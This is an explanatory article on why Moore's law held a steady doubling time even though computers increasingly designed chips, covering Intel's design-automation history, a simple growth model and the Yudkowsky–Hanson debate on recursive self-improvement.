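# Why computers designing computers produced steady exponential growth and not accelerating growth

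## How computers came to design computers

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on an economical computer chip doubles at a regular interval, usually given as two years. Gordon Moore, a chemist who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, published the first version in 1965, and the industry kept roughly to that pace for decades before it slowed. Over those decades, engineers handed more and more of the work of designing chips to electronic design automation (EDA) software, which ran on computers built with the previous generation of chips. The doubling time stayed roughly constant rather than shrinking, even though every improvement in computers also improved the equipment for making the next one. Engineers, economists and forecasters have offered several explanations.

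### Transistors, chips and fabs

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A few transistors wired together make a gate, which computes a simple logical function such as AND or OR. Engineers combine gates into adders, registers and whole processors. A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries the transistors and the wiring between them. Intel's 4004, released in 1971, was the first commercial microprocessor (a processor on a single chip) and had about 2,300 transistors. By 2012, an Intel Itanium processor had more than three billion, according to Bahar, Jones and colleagues (2020) in *Workshops on Extreme Scale Design Automation (ESDA)*.

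Designing a chip means deciding which transistors it needs, how they connect and where each one sits on the silicon. The result is information, in the form of a geometric pattern for each layer of the chip. A fab, the factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, then physically reproduces those patterns. Its engineers worry about light, chemistry and heat, and hardly at all about what the circuit computes. In the 1970s the two jobs still overlapped, because designers had to know how a particular manufacturing process behaved to draw anything that would work. Around 1980 Carver Mead and Lynn Conway published design rules that expressed minimum widths and spacings as multiples of a single length, lambda. Bahar and colleagues credit these rules with enabling people with no background in device physics to lay out circuits. Design and manufacturing later separated commercially as well, and many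 firms now design chips without owning a fab.

### One processor, from specification to test

*Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, by Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and two other longtime Intel engineers, is the fullest inside account of how design work moved from people to software. The engineers warn that it relies partly on memory, but it gives the order of events in detail.

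A processor project starts with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast, and how much silicon and power it can use. In 1971 a few engineers worked this out on paper. People still make these decisions, but they now have software to test their ideas. Joe Schutz, who directed microprocessor design at Intel in the late 1990s, described the process in *Computer-Aided Design Assumes Greater Burden in Chip Maturation*, an article from the defence-electronics association AFCEA. His team listed every idea that might improve performance, ranked them, removed those that needed too many transistors, and then wrote a coarse software model of the processor that could run code.

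Next comes the logic description, which specifies what the circuit does at each tick of its clock. In the early 1970s, Intel's engineers drew schematics in pencil, transistor by transistor, instead of writing such a description. Designers today write code in a hardware description language such as Verilog, usually at the register-transfer level (RTL), where they specify what value each storage element will hold after the next tick without mentioning transistors.

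An engineer or a program must then turn the description into gates. On early processors, engineers did this as they drew the schematic, using circuit tricks that packed transistors tightly but that no simple gate symbol could represent. Logic synthesis programs now do the translation. *The Dawn of AI-Native EDA* (Ho, Khan and colleagues, 2024) divides it into three steps: the program expands the code into a generic network of logic, simplifies the network, and maps it onto real gates from a library, trading off power, performance and area (PPA) as it goes.

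The gates do not yet have locations on the chip. In 1971 draftsmen drew every transistor and wire, and during the decade Intel moved its drawings onto dedicated graphics computers because the layouts had become too complicated to maintain on paper. Placement and routing software now does nearly all of this work. It arranges the major blocks and the power grid, places connected gates close together, builds the tree of wires that carries the clock signal to all parts of the chip at nearly the same time, and then routes the remaining connections.

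Verification, the checking of a design before manufacture, runs alongside all these stages because fixing a mistake on silicon requires a new set of masks and months of waiting. Intel's engineers of the 1970s traced the logic by hand and had a circuit simulator, derived from Berkeley's SPICE, that could handle a few hundred transistors at a time. Engineers now simulate the whole processor, emulate it on special programmable hardware, which is much faster, and use formal methods that prove two descriptions equivalent without trying any inputs. Trying every input is impractical because a multiplier for two 32-bit numbers alone has 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. Ho and colleagues put verification and testing at 60 to 70 per cent of all engineering effort. Once the layout has passed its last checks against the fab's rules and the circuit it should represent, the team sends it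 off for manufacture, a step called tape-out.

The fab needs a mask for each layer of a chip, a plate that passes light in some places and blocks it in others. In 1971, technicians cut the patterns by hand from a red film, Rubylith, at hundreds of times their final size, and a camera shrank them. Many features on modern chips are smaller than the wavelength of the light that prints them, so a mask that copied the design would print the wrong shapes. Software therefore calculates how to distort the mask so that it prints the intended pattern, which engineers call computational lithography.

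Fabrication repeats one cycle many times. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, exposes it through a mask, washes part of the film away, and etches, deposits or implants material where the surface is bare. In 1971 operators aligned the masks by eye and carried the wafers from station to station. Robots and computer-controlled machines do both now, but automation does not speed up the chemistry, and a wafer in an advanced process commonly spends two months or more in the fab.

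Last, a tester feeds input patterns to the finished chips and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Up to the 80286 of 1982, Intel teams found most of the signal paths that were too slow only at this stage, using an instrument that lengthened a single clock pulse to see whether the failure went away. Engineers now find such paths before manufacture. Designers today also add circuits used only for testing, some of which let the chip test itself, and the expected outputs come from the simulation model.

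### Intel's tools, processor by processor

Gelsinger and colleagues point out that Moore worried in his 1965 paper that engineers might be unable to define and design products whose complexity was growing so fast. Their figures show the scale of the problem at Intel, and the table's last column comes from their narrative.

| Processor | Year | Transistors | How Intel's engineers designed the logic |
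|---|---|---|---|
| 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | Pencil-and-paper schematics |
| 8086 | 1978 | 29,000 | Transistor-level schematics still; a first logic simulator failed |
| 80286 | 1982 | 134,000 | Software model first, then schematics by hand |
| 80386 | 1985 | 275,000 | Automatic synthesis and layout for most control logic |
| 486 | 1989 | 1.2 million | Automatic path from description to layout for control logic |
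| Pentium | 1993 | 3.1 million | The same, plus mathematical checks of hand-drawn circuits |

The first attempt to simulate logic went badly. In the mid-1970s Intel wrote a gate-level simulator, LOCIS, and the 8086 team converted its schematics for it, but the program's generic gates did not match the team's unusual circuits, and it produced too many irrelevant timing warnings. Engineers then turned to ordinary programming languages. A 1978 FORTRAN program modelled the logic of the 8087, a companion chip for arithmetic, after people had worked out that logic from the schematics. For the 80286, the team wrote the model first and drew the schematics from it.

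The larger change came with the 386. Albert Yu, who managed Intel's microprocessor division, wanted a new processor every two years and thought that only new tools could sustain that pace. He and Pat Gelsinger, a young engineer in charge of design methods, visited the University of California, Berkeley, where Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli's group was writing programs for synthesis and layout. One of these, TimberWolf, placed gates by simulated annealing. It moved gates at random, keeping the moves that shortened the wiring and some that lengthened it, so that it did not settle too early on a mediocre arrangement. As the run went on, it accepted fewer of the moves that lengthened the wiring. The method seemed chaotic to the Intel engineers, but it produced good layouts when given plenty of time on an IBM mainframe.

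The 486 had four times as many transistors as the 386. Its managers doubted that they could afford, find, train or manage a team much larger than the hundred or so people who eventually designed it. Intel stationed an engineer at Berkeley for two years, defined its own hardware description language, and built a system that turned control logic written in that language into finished layout without hand-drawn schematics. People still drew the datapath, the regular part of the chip that does the arithmetic, because they could make it denser and faster than the system could. On the Pentium, the datapath then became the bottleneck, and new layout tools, together with some basic training, tripled the layout designers' productivity within weeks.

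Gelsinger and colleagues write that whenever a task became too painful by the old method, somebody devised a new method and a tool for it. Intel could not have kept up by hiring exponentially more engineers, so it automated whatever was consuming the most labour at the time. The company therefore brought in much of its automation to hold a two-year schedule that it had already set.

By the early 1990s, Intel was using computers built around one generation of its processors to design the next. The 386 team had worked on mainframes, but its successors moved to workstations and were keen to design the 486 on 386 machines and the Pentium on 486 machines. Intel also pooled its workstations around the world, so that verification jobs could run on machines in other time zones while their users slept.

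### Steady and accelerating growth

The transistor counts above doubled about every 2.1 years on average, and the later doublings came no faster than the earlier ones. Growth with a constant doubling time is steady exponential growth. People often loosely call it accelerating because the absolute increases get larger. The Pentium had nearly two million more transistors than the 486, for example, while the 4004 had only 2,300 in total. In the stricter sense used here, accelerating growth is growth whose doubling time keeps getting shorter. The next table compares a quantity that doubles every two years with one in which each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the last.

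| Doublings completed | Size (start = 1) | Steady: length of latest doubling | Steady: years elapsed | Accelerating: length of latest doubling | Accelerating: years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 | 2 years | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 years | 4 | 1.6 years | 3.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 years | 6 | 1.3 years | 4.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 years | 10 | 10 months | 6.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 years | 20 | 3 months | 8.9 |

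The two are hard to tell apart at first. By the tenth doubling the accelerating quantity is eleven years ahead.

### Why the doubling time might have shrunk

In the late 1990s, AFCEA described a loop in which more powerful processors make complex design software possible, and that software is used to design the next generation of processors. Bryan Ackland, who headed a chip research department at Bell Labs, told AFCEA that the industry could not have built its current chips six or seven years earlier, even with the factories to make them, because the design tools would not have been good enough.

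Some people also concluded that the loop must speed progress up. In a comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Tim Tyler was willing to defend the claim that the developments in each generation "cumulatively accelerate the rate of progress" towards the next. Yudkowsky took the other side in the post. The biologist Richard Dawkins had expressed a looser version of the idea in his Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, *Growing Up in the Universe* (1991). According to Wikipedia's article on the lectures, he described the rapid evolution of the human brain as "self-feeding coevolution", using the joint development of computer hardware and software as an analogy. He also spoke of software innovations "taking off into a progressive, self-feeding spiral". This was not a prediction about Moore's law, but it reflects the same expectation that a process that feeds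 itself ought to take off.

Between the 4004 and the Itanium of 2012, the number of transistors on Intel's largest chips doubled about twenty times. If each doubling had taken 5 per cent less time than the one before, starting from two years, the twentieth would have taken about nine months. No such speed-up occurred, although a reduction of 1 per cent each time would have left the interval at about twenty months, which would be much harder to spot. Why did the doubling time not shrink, when better computers made better design tools and those tools went into making better computers?

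Some writers argue that the pace was never steady. Others think the limit was the fab, because engineers have to try each new process on real wafers and wait for the results, however fast their computers are. Another explanation is that Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors could run faster at the same power per unit of chip area, failed in the mid-2000s, and the speed of a single processor, including the one on the designer's desk, levelled off. Larger chips also need more simulation and checking, which may have used up the added computing power as fast as it arrived. Human designers still had to decide what to build, and they think no faster than they did in 1971. On an economic view, investors and customers set the pace, since a company that has just paid for a fab wants to earn its money back before it builds the next. Each doubling may also have been harder than the last,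 by roughly enough to cancel the gains from better tools.

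## When a feedback loop speeds growth up

A savings account contains a feedback loop, because each year's interest earns interest the next year. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the balance always takes about 70 years to double. A writer on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy uses such an account to show that exponential growth need not lead to an explosion. The doubling time would shrink only if the bank raised the interest rate as the balance grew.

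For chips, the question is whether the growth rate of computing power rises as computers get better. Better computers raise that rate because designers get more done with them, but past progress may lower it because engineers tend to make the easy improvements first. A small model of the kind economists use to study growth combines the two effects.

### A model with two exponents

Let S be computing power, meaning how much a computer of a given price can do. Let H be human effort, the amount of work that engineers and scientists put into improving chips each year. Let g be the growth rate of S.

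The model writes research effort as H^(1−α) × S^α, where H stands for the people and S for the speed of their computers. The feedback exponent α is the percentage by which research effort rises when the computers become 1 per cent faster. It ranges from 0, where faster computers make no difference, to 1, where research effort depends only on computer speed. With α = 0.3, computers ten times as fast would double what the same people get done.

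Research productivity is the rate of improvement that each unit of effort produces. In the model, it equals c × S^(−β), where c is a constant. The difficulty exponent β is the percentage by which research productivity falls when computers become 1 per cent better. If β = 0.3, making computers ten times as good halves the percentage improvement from each unit of effort.

Multiplying effort by productivity gives the growth rate:

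g = c·H^(1−α)·S^(α−β)

Suppose first that H stays constant. If α = β, the exponent on S is zero, so g never changes and growth is steadily exponential. If α > β, each improvement in computers raises the growth rate, so the doubling time shrinks. If α < β, each improvement lowers the growth rate and the doubling time lengthens, even though better computers still help the designers.

When S doubles, g changes by a factor of 2^(α−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−α) times as long as the one before. If α exceeds β by 0.1, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last, and if α falls short of β by 0.1, each takes about 7 per cent longer.

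| Doublings completed | α − β = +0.1: next doubling | Years elapsed | α − β = 0: next doubling | Years elapsed | α − β = −0.1: next doubling | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 months | 8.7 | 2 years | 10 | 2.8 years | 11.5 |
| 10 | 12 months | 14.9 | 2 years | 20 | 4 years | 27.9 |
| 20 | 6 months | 22.4 | 2 years | 40 | 8 years | 83.6 |
| 30 | 3 months | 26.1 | 2 years | 60 | 16 years | 195 |

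With α − β = +0.1, successive doublings take 2 years, 1.87 years, 1.74 years and so on. Infinitely many of these doublings fit into about 30 years, and the date when growth becomes infinite is called a singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) showed that growth in proportion to x^((n+1)/n) reaches infinity at time n, so any surplus leads to a singularity and a smaller surplus only postpones it. A surplus of 0.01 would put it nearly 290 years away.

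In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) points out that a model can fit for decades and then stop applying when some factor that it leaves out takes over. He therefore disagrees with some economists who have argued that, because no real quantity becomes infinite, only the exponential case can describe the growth of knowledge. For chips, an obvious candidate for the missing factor is the time it takes to make them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper about AI systems that improve themselves, argues more generally that faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once a trip round the loop could not get any shorter. In the +0.1 case, the doubling time would fall to two months after about 27 years, and by then a single wafer would take at least that long to make.

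Suppose that computing power doubled every two years for forty years while human effort stayed the same. If α had exceeded β by 0.1, growth would have run away ten years before the end. If α had fallen short by 0.1, there would have been about thirteen doublings instead of twenty, and the thirteenth would have taken four and a half years. Even a gap of 0.01 would have moved the doubling time from 24 months to about 21 if α were larger, or 28 if β were, which is roughly the most drift that could go unnoticed. So α and β would have to match to within about 0.01. That would be an odd coincidence if both were large, since α depends on design software and how engineers work with it, while β depends mostly on the physics of small transistors. If both were close to zero, they could match without any coincidence. Alternatively, human effort may not have stayed constant.

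### When human effort grows

Growing human effort changes the result a good deal. Let H grow at a rate n each year, and let α be smaller than β. New people raise the growth rate by (1−α)n per cent a year, and mounting difficulty, net of better tools, lowers it by (β−α)g per cent a year. The second amount depends on g itself. If computing power grows very fast, difficulty piles up faster than new staff can offset it, and growth slows. If computing power grows slowly, the new staff get ahead and growth picks up. The growth rate settles where the two amounts are equal:

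g = (1−α)n/(β−α)

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.4, values chosen only for easy arithmetic, computing power settles into doubling every two years if human effort doubles every eight. This pace is stable, because half of any small departure from it disappears in about ten years. The constant c does not appear in the formula, so a one-off invention that makes all research more productive causes a burst of progress, after which the old pace returns.

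In this example, the feedback loop makes growth faster but doesn't make it accelerate. If α were zero, so that better computers no longer helped the designers, the same hiring would produce a doubling only every 3.2 years. With the feedback, the doubling time is a constant two years.

If H, the workforce, stops growing, the growth rate starts to decline. If α were equal to β or larger, a growing workforce would make the doubling time shrink. Within this model, an industry that kept adding people and still held a constant pace must therefore have had α below β. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that fit this pattern, with semiconductors among the industries where steady progress has needed ever more research effort.

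### Engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them

The best-known argument about the chip loop predates these estimates. In late 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether an AI that could improve itself would race ahead of everyone else. They later collected the exchange in a book. Yudkowsky wrote *Sustained Strong Recursion* partly to answer Tim Tyler's repeated objection that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers used computers.

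Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. After hearing about compound interest, the friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, spends the $500 too, and believes he is using recursion. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there. For exponential growth, he has to keep reinvesting what the bonds pay. If he held $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvested 80 per cent of the payments, his holdings would grow by 4 per cent a year. If he reinvested a thousandth of his earnings, the loop would be real but too weak to notice for a long time. Yudkowsky compares the single bond to a self-optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions and can also translate itself. It speeds itself up once and then improves no further.

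We can test how strong the loop in the story is by giving the friend a $10,000 windfall and seeing whether his income grows faster afterwards. Yudkowsky applied a similar test to Moore's law. He imagined Intel's engineers working with ten-year-old computers from 1998, and then with computers from 2018 that they could use but not open to learn how they were made. Taking 18 months as the normal doubling time, he guessed 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the new ones. He thought a tenfold speed-up, to a doubling every 1.8 months, was far too much to expect. He said that he did not work at Intel and invited correction, and a former Intel employee replied in the comments that computing power mattered much more than his guesses implied.

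Yudkowsky's guess puts α near 0.012, because ten years of doublings every 18 months make a computer about 100 times as powerful, and going from 18 months to 17 is a gain in speed of about 6 per cent. The tenfold speed-up he dismissed would need an α of about 0.5. With α at 0.012, twenty doublings would shorten a two-year doubling time only to about 20 months, even if the doublings never got any harder. If Yudkowsky guessed right, the missing acceleration is not much of a puzzle, because the loop was too weak for its effect to show. He drew a similar conclusion in the comments, writing that a weak effect would leave the exponential to be explained by something else, perhaps the market for computing power.

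His contrasting case is deliberately unrealistic. He supposes that the engineers are themselves software, running on the chips that their own fabs make, along with the customers and investors, and with robots that keep pace. In the real world, engineers think at a constant speed, so nobody can tell from the record whether Moore's law is exponential in calendar time or in the time that engineers spend working. Yudkowsky takes it to be working time. Let y be the working time that the engineers have experienced, and let computer speed be e^y. Since the engineers now run at computer speed, they experience time at that rate too:

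dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant, and it goes to infinity when t reaches C. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky's longer treatment, gives the same calculation in months. Computing speed doubles in 18 months, then in 9 because the engineers now think twice as fast, then in 4.5, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take 36 months in total. This is the case α = 1 and β = 0 in the model above. The sky-drop test also gives a very different result here, because chips from six doublings ahead would make these engineers progress 64 times as fast.

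Moravec had done essentially the same calculation nine years earlier in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), where each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a constant rate, the result is an ordinary Moore's law, but if computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, the result is a singularity. His mixed case, in which people work steadily while computers contribute more and more, is the most relevant to the history of chips. Growth looks like the ordinary Moore's law for a long time, and the curve bends upwards only when the computers' contribution catches up with the people's. A steady record could therefore come from a loop that has not yet become strong. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between better chips powering better design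 tools and AI systems that replace people in a growing share of the research.

In *Hard Takeoff*, another post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that when a process feeds back into itself, it should either peter out or explode, because steady growth needs exactly the right amount of diminishing returns. He is right if the workforce is constant, since α then has to equal β. But if the workforce is growing and α is below β, growth settles into a steady exponential for a wide range of values. Moore's law therefore didn't need an exact match between α and β to keep a steady pace, if the industry kept adding people. This would not apply to software engineers running on chips they designed, because almost all of their research effort would come from the chips, with no separate growth in human effort to set the pace.

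Rising difficulty could still stop them, and Yudkowsky takes up that objection in the 2013 paper. He had once asked Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, why his chart of Moore's law continued on the same trend past the point where computers far surpassed human brains. Kurzweil answered on the spot, roughly, that the difficulty of improving chips might rise as fast as machines' ability to improve them. Yudkowsky replies that any smooth rise in difficulty steep enough to hold back computer-based researchers would also have kept human engineers below exponential growth, yet they achieved it.

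This reply can be checked against the model. With α = 1, only a β of at least 1 prevents a runaway. If a fixed number of human engineers had worked without help from computers, a β of 1 would have made computing power rise by equal amounts each year, but it grew exponentially. A growing workforce weakens the reply, because people could have kept growth exponential even with a β of 1. To do so, they would have had to double their own effort as often as the chips doubled. Yudkowsky notes that Intel's researcher-hours and spending did grow exponentially, but more slowly than computing power. He also quotes Carl Shulman's comment on a draft that Intel does not employ 343 million people. So β was probably below 1, and Yudkowsky's conclusion about engineers running on chips holds up, provided that their robots and experiments speed up as well. He admits that this is a large proviso. Fast-thinking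 researchers might spend most of their time waiting for slow hands and instruments.

### Hanson's and Tyler's replies

In the comments to the 2008 post, Hanson objected that "recursive" could mean two things. If it means accelerating growth, it is an open question whether people who speed up their own research are an example. It can also mean a loop of factors in which each helps the next to grow, but then it is an open question whether growth accelerates, and Hanson wrote that loops without acceleration certainly exist.

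He had given the mathematics in 1999, in an email discussion of Moravec's equations. Hanson (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, starts from the usual assumption among economists that each factor of growth, taken alone, has diminishing returns:

dY/dt = F1^a1 × F2^a2 × F3^a3 × …

Here Y is output, the F's are factors such as capital, technology, population and skill, and each exponent is below 1. Raising one factor while the rest stay fixed brings smaller and smaller gains. If the exponents add up to more than 1, raising all the factors together brings increasing returns. Otherwise, the factors can keep increasing one another, but growth never becomes faster than exponential. Hanson therefore asks whether a new technology pushes the sum above 1. He also complained that writers who invent growth equations from scratch ignore fifty years of economic research, and argued that they should start with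 equations that already fit past growth.

Sandberg describes a growth model in which capital and past inventions together cause a runaway with a constant population, although neither would do so alone. A design-tool loop that is weak by itself could likewise combine with others, such as one in which better chips increase sales and the sales pay for more research. Cunningham and colleagues add up the strengths of all the loops and check whether the total passes the threshold for acceleration. A record of steady growth therefore limits the total strength of the loops but does not show how that strength was divided among them.

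Yudkowsky answered Hanson that what matters is how much changes when someone intervenes. He asked whether Intel's progress would change tremendously or only by a fraction if it had far more or far less computing power. Hanson said that he could not see where "tremendous" began. In the model, one possible threshold is the point where α passes β, because growth then accelerates with a constant workforce. An α of 0.1 would accelerate growth if β were 0.01 but not if β were 0.3.

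Tyler accepted that different computers on the desks at Intel would make little difference, but he called that the wrong calculation. Intel's chips are also used by the people who write its design software, those who design monitors and other components, and those who put online the information its engineers look up. A fair test would have to take ten years of progress away from all of them. Tyler said this wider cycle of improvement is the reason for steady progress. On this view, the observed trend already includes the loop, so a forecaster who extends the trend has no reason to add an extra speed-up for it.

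The first part of Tyler's reply is a good objection to the 17-and-19-month guess, which is about one company and so probably underestimates α. His further claim is possible, but the steadiness of the trend is poor evidence for it. A constant workforce would produce the same steady doubling time whether α and β were both 0.3 or both zero, but taking the loop away would slow progress only in the first case.

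## Whether the growth was ever steady

Yudkowsky and Tyler disagreed about the feedback loop, but both assumed that chips had improved at a steady pace. Tuomi denied this in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), arguing that no common version of Moore's law had ever been valid and that people who cited it picked whichever version and data happened to match. If he was right, there was no constant doubling time to explain.

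### Four quantities under one name

People use the name Moore's law for trends in at least four quantities: transistors per chip, transistor density, cost per transistor and computing per dollar. The number of transistors per chip is their density multiplied by the chip's area, so a manufacturer can double it by doubling the area alone. Cost per transistor is the cost of processing a square millimetre of silicon multiplied by the area per transistor, adjusted for defective chips. Computing per dollar also depends on how fast the transistors switch, how much work the processor does per clock cycle, whether memory and software keep up, and what the seller charges.

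These quantities can grow at different rates in the same product. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, reports that makers of DRAM, the usual main memory of a computer, brought out a new generation about every three years from the mid-1970s. Each generation had four times as many bits per chip, so the number of bits doubled about every 18 months. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, plotted 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density doubled only about every 26 months. Improvements in the manufacturing process alone halved the area of a circuit element every three years. Larger chips and more compact memory cells accounted for the rest of the growth in bits per chip.

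All of these rates are constant, though, so confusion over names doesn't by itself show that the pace was irregular. Tuomi's case depends on the rates themselves having changed, and several of them did.

### From one year to two

Moore's 1965 article was about cost. Putting more components on a chip made each one cheaper, until defects spoiled so many of the larger chips that the saving disappeared. The number of components that made each one cheapest was about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965. Moore expected this number to double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, points out that the graph behind the forecast had only four real data points, from four consecutive years.

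Moore checked his forecast in 1975, and Tuomi points out several problems with the check. Moore's newest example was a memory chip of 16,384 bits that had not yet gone on sale. He plotted it at about 32,000 components but calculated as if it had 64,000. He had also switched, without saying so, from the cheapest chips to the most complex ones. Mollick adds that the chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore later explained that it was hard to find any from those years that came close to the limit. Robert Noyce, who co-founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the chart in two magazines in 1977 under a caption that seemed to apply to chips in general. Mollick thinks this is how the public came to believe in an unbroken trend.

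These are fair complaints about the chart, but they hardly change the rate. Intel introduced a memory chip in 1975 with about 16,000 transistors and about as many capacitors. Going from 64 components to 32,000 in ten years takes nine doublings, or one every 13 months, compared with the ten doublings Moore predicted.

The yearly doubling then stopped. Moore had attributed the growth since 1959 to chips that were about 20 times larger, finer lines that packed components 32 times more densely, and better circuit layouts, which accounted for the remaining factor of 100. He expected the gains from layout to end once designers had used up the wasted space, so he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by the end of the decade. According to Mollick, it lengthened almost at once, because the type of memory expected to deliver the last of those gains turned out to be too sensitive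 to natural radiation. The first change in the pace of Moore's law was therefore a slowdown to about half the earlier rate, just as Intel's designers were moving their drawings from paper to computers.

### The 18 months, and Intel's processors

Moore denied being the source of the popular claim that chips double every 18 months: "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years." He attributed the figure to an Intel colleague, David House, who had combined the two-year doubling of transistors with rising clock speeds. Tuomi objects that people were already quoting 18 months in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising slowly. Flamm's explanation fits the dates better. He traces the figure to memory chips, which quadrupled in capacity every three years, equivalent to doubling every 18 months.

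A doubling time of 18 months was never right for processors. If transistor counts had doubled that often since the 4004, Intel's leading processor of 2000 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than the 42 million it had. Tuomi fitted growth curves to all of Intel's processors and got a doubling time of about 22 months for the first decade, 33 months after the 386, and 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. This is his best evidence that the growth was slowing as well as uneven.

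Tuomi's case against steady growth is weaker than it looks. He counted every model, including cheaper variants that Intel released years after the original with the same number of transistors, and his Pentium period covers only a few years. His end points, 2,250 transistors in 1971 and 42 million in 2000, give one doubling about every 25 months. But he is right that growth was irregular along the way. In 1998 the Celeron went from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within months because Intel moved fast memory from separate chips onto the processor. Transistor counts kept up their average growth partly because Intel changed what a processor chip contained.

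### A faster node cycle, then a slower one

The clearest speed-up in manufacturing came in the mid-1990s. Until then, a new process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, had arrived about every three years. Each node shrank the smallest features by 30 per cent and so halved the area of a circuit element. After that, nodes came every two years. Industry road maps first dated the change to 1995 and later to 1998. Flamm calculates that a three-year cycle lowers the cost of a transistor by about 21 per cent a year and a two-year cycle by almost 30 per cent, if the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays the same.

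He offers two causes. The first is a road map that SEMATECH, a research consortium of US chip makers, sponsored in the early 1990s to bring in new processes sooner and help American firms compete. A new node needs lenses, materials, machines and software from many suppliers, and they could use the road map, which later became international, to see when the others would be ready. The second is that Intel was catching up. It had left the memory business in 1985 and let its manufacturing slip, and by 1991 it was three years behind the memory makers. It began to adopt a new node every two years while the rest of the industry still took three, and it caught up in 1997. Some of Intel's acceleration therefore came from adopting processes that other firms already had.

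Flamm thinks the feedback loop from faster computers was at work. But if it had set the interval between nodes, the interval should have kept shrinking. Instead, it fell once, from three years to two, and stayed there until 2014.

Intel then fell behind its two-year schedule. It shipped its first 14 nm processors in 2014, officially abandoned the schedule in its 2016 annual report, and eventually delayed its 10 nm processors to late 2019 at the earliest, which stretched the gap between nodes to nearly five years.

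Even in the good years, growth was less regular than the schedule suggests. Figures that Intel gave its shareholders imply that the average area per transistor shrank by 38 per cent at each node from 2002 to 2012, instead of the expected 50, mainly because the wiring had become more complicated. At that rate, density doubles every 2.9 years, although a new node arrives every two. Flamm is puzzled that the reported shrinkage was exactly the same for five generations in a row, and suspects that Intel published a trend line instead of measurements.

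*Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022) reports that density has more recently taken over three years to double. It proposes replacing the exponential with a curve that bends gradually, in which the logarithm of density grows in proportion to x/ln x, where x is the number of years since 1943. But if density doubled every two years in 1975, this formula gives a doubling time of at most two and a half years by 2021, so the slowdown it reports must have been more abrupt than the curve predicts.

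### The cost of a transistor

Intel's figures show the cost of a transistor falling by 14 to 18 per cent a year from 2002 to 2012, and by 22 per cent a year during the transition to 14 nm. Both rates are well below the 30 per cent a year expected from a two-year cycle. A move to larger, 450 mm wafers around 2012 was supposed to bring wafer costs back down, but it never happened.

Other companies were more pessimistic. Around the 20 nm node, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design chips and pay others to make them, complained publicly that their costs per transistor were no longer falling as they used to. Samsung's director of foundry marketing said that cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm and would keep rising. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm node for their graphics chips and waited five years for the next one. The disagreement is partly about which costs to count. Some published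 charts probably include the fixed cost of designing a chip and making its masks, which has grown enormously, while others cover only wafer processing.

*Life Post Moore's Law*, a more recent set of slides by the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz, lists the price of a TSMC wafer as $10,000 at 7 nm, $16,000 at 5 nm and $20,000 at 3 nm, with transistor density rising 1.8-fold at the first step and 1.3-fold at the second. These figures imply that a transistor became about 11 per cent cheaper at 5 nm and another 4 per cent cheaper at 3 nm, before any allowance for defects or design costs. Horowitz joked on the slide about trusting figures found on the web, so they are rough. Still, the two generations together appear to have reduced the price of a transistor by less than one ordinary year used to.

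### Two centuries of computing costs

Transistors matter to a chip designer mainly for the computing they provide. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected price and performance figures for 253 devices, from hand arithmetic to the computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He measured the oldest machines by how long they took to add, early computers by a formula that included memory and word length, and recent ones by standard test programs. He calculated cost by assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, 10 per cent interest and 10 per cent depreciation, and added running costs where he could.

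Depending on the measure, computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual calculation. Nearly all of the improvement came after a break that Nordhaus dates to about 1944. Before then, the cost of computing fell by a few per cent a year, which was not unusual for the economy of the time. The table uses his figures for the median machine of each period. His rates are logarithmic, so a fall of 69 per cent a year means the cost halves every year.

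| Periods compared | Fall in cost per year (logarithmic) | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s to 1950s | 39% | 21 months |
| 1950s to 1960s | 43% | 19 months |
| 1960s to 1970s | 31% | 27 months |
| 1970s to 1980s | 29% | 29 months |
| 1980s to 1990s | 74% | 11 months |
| 1990s to 2000–06 | 61% | 14 months |

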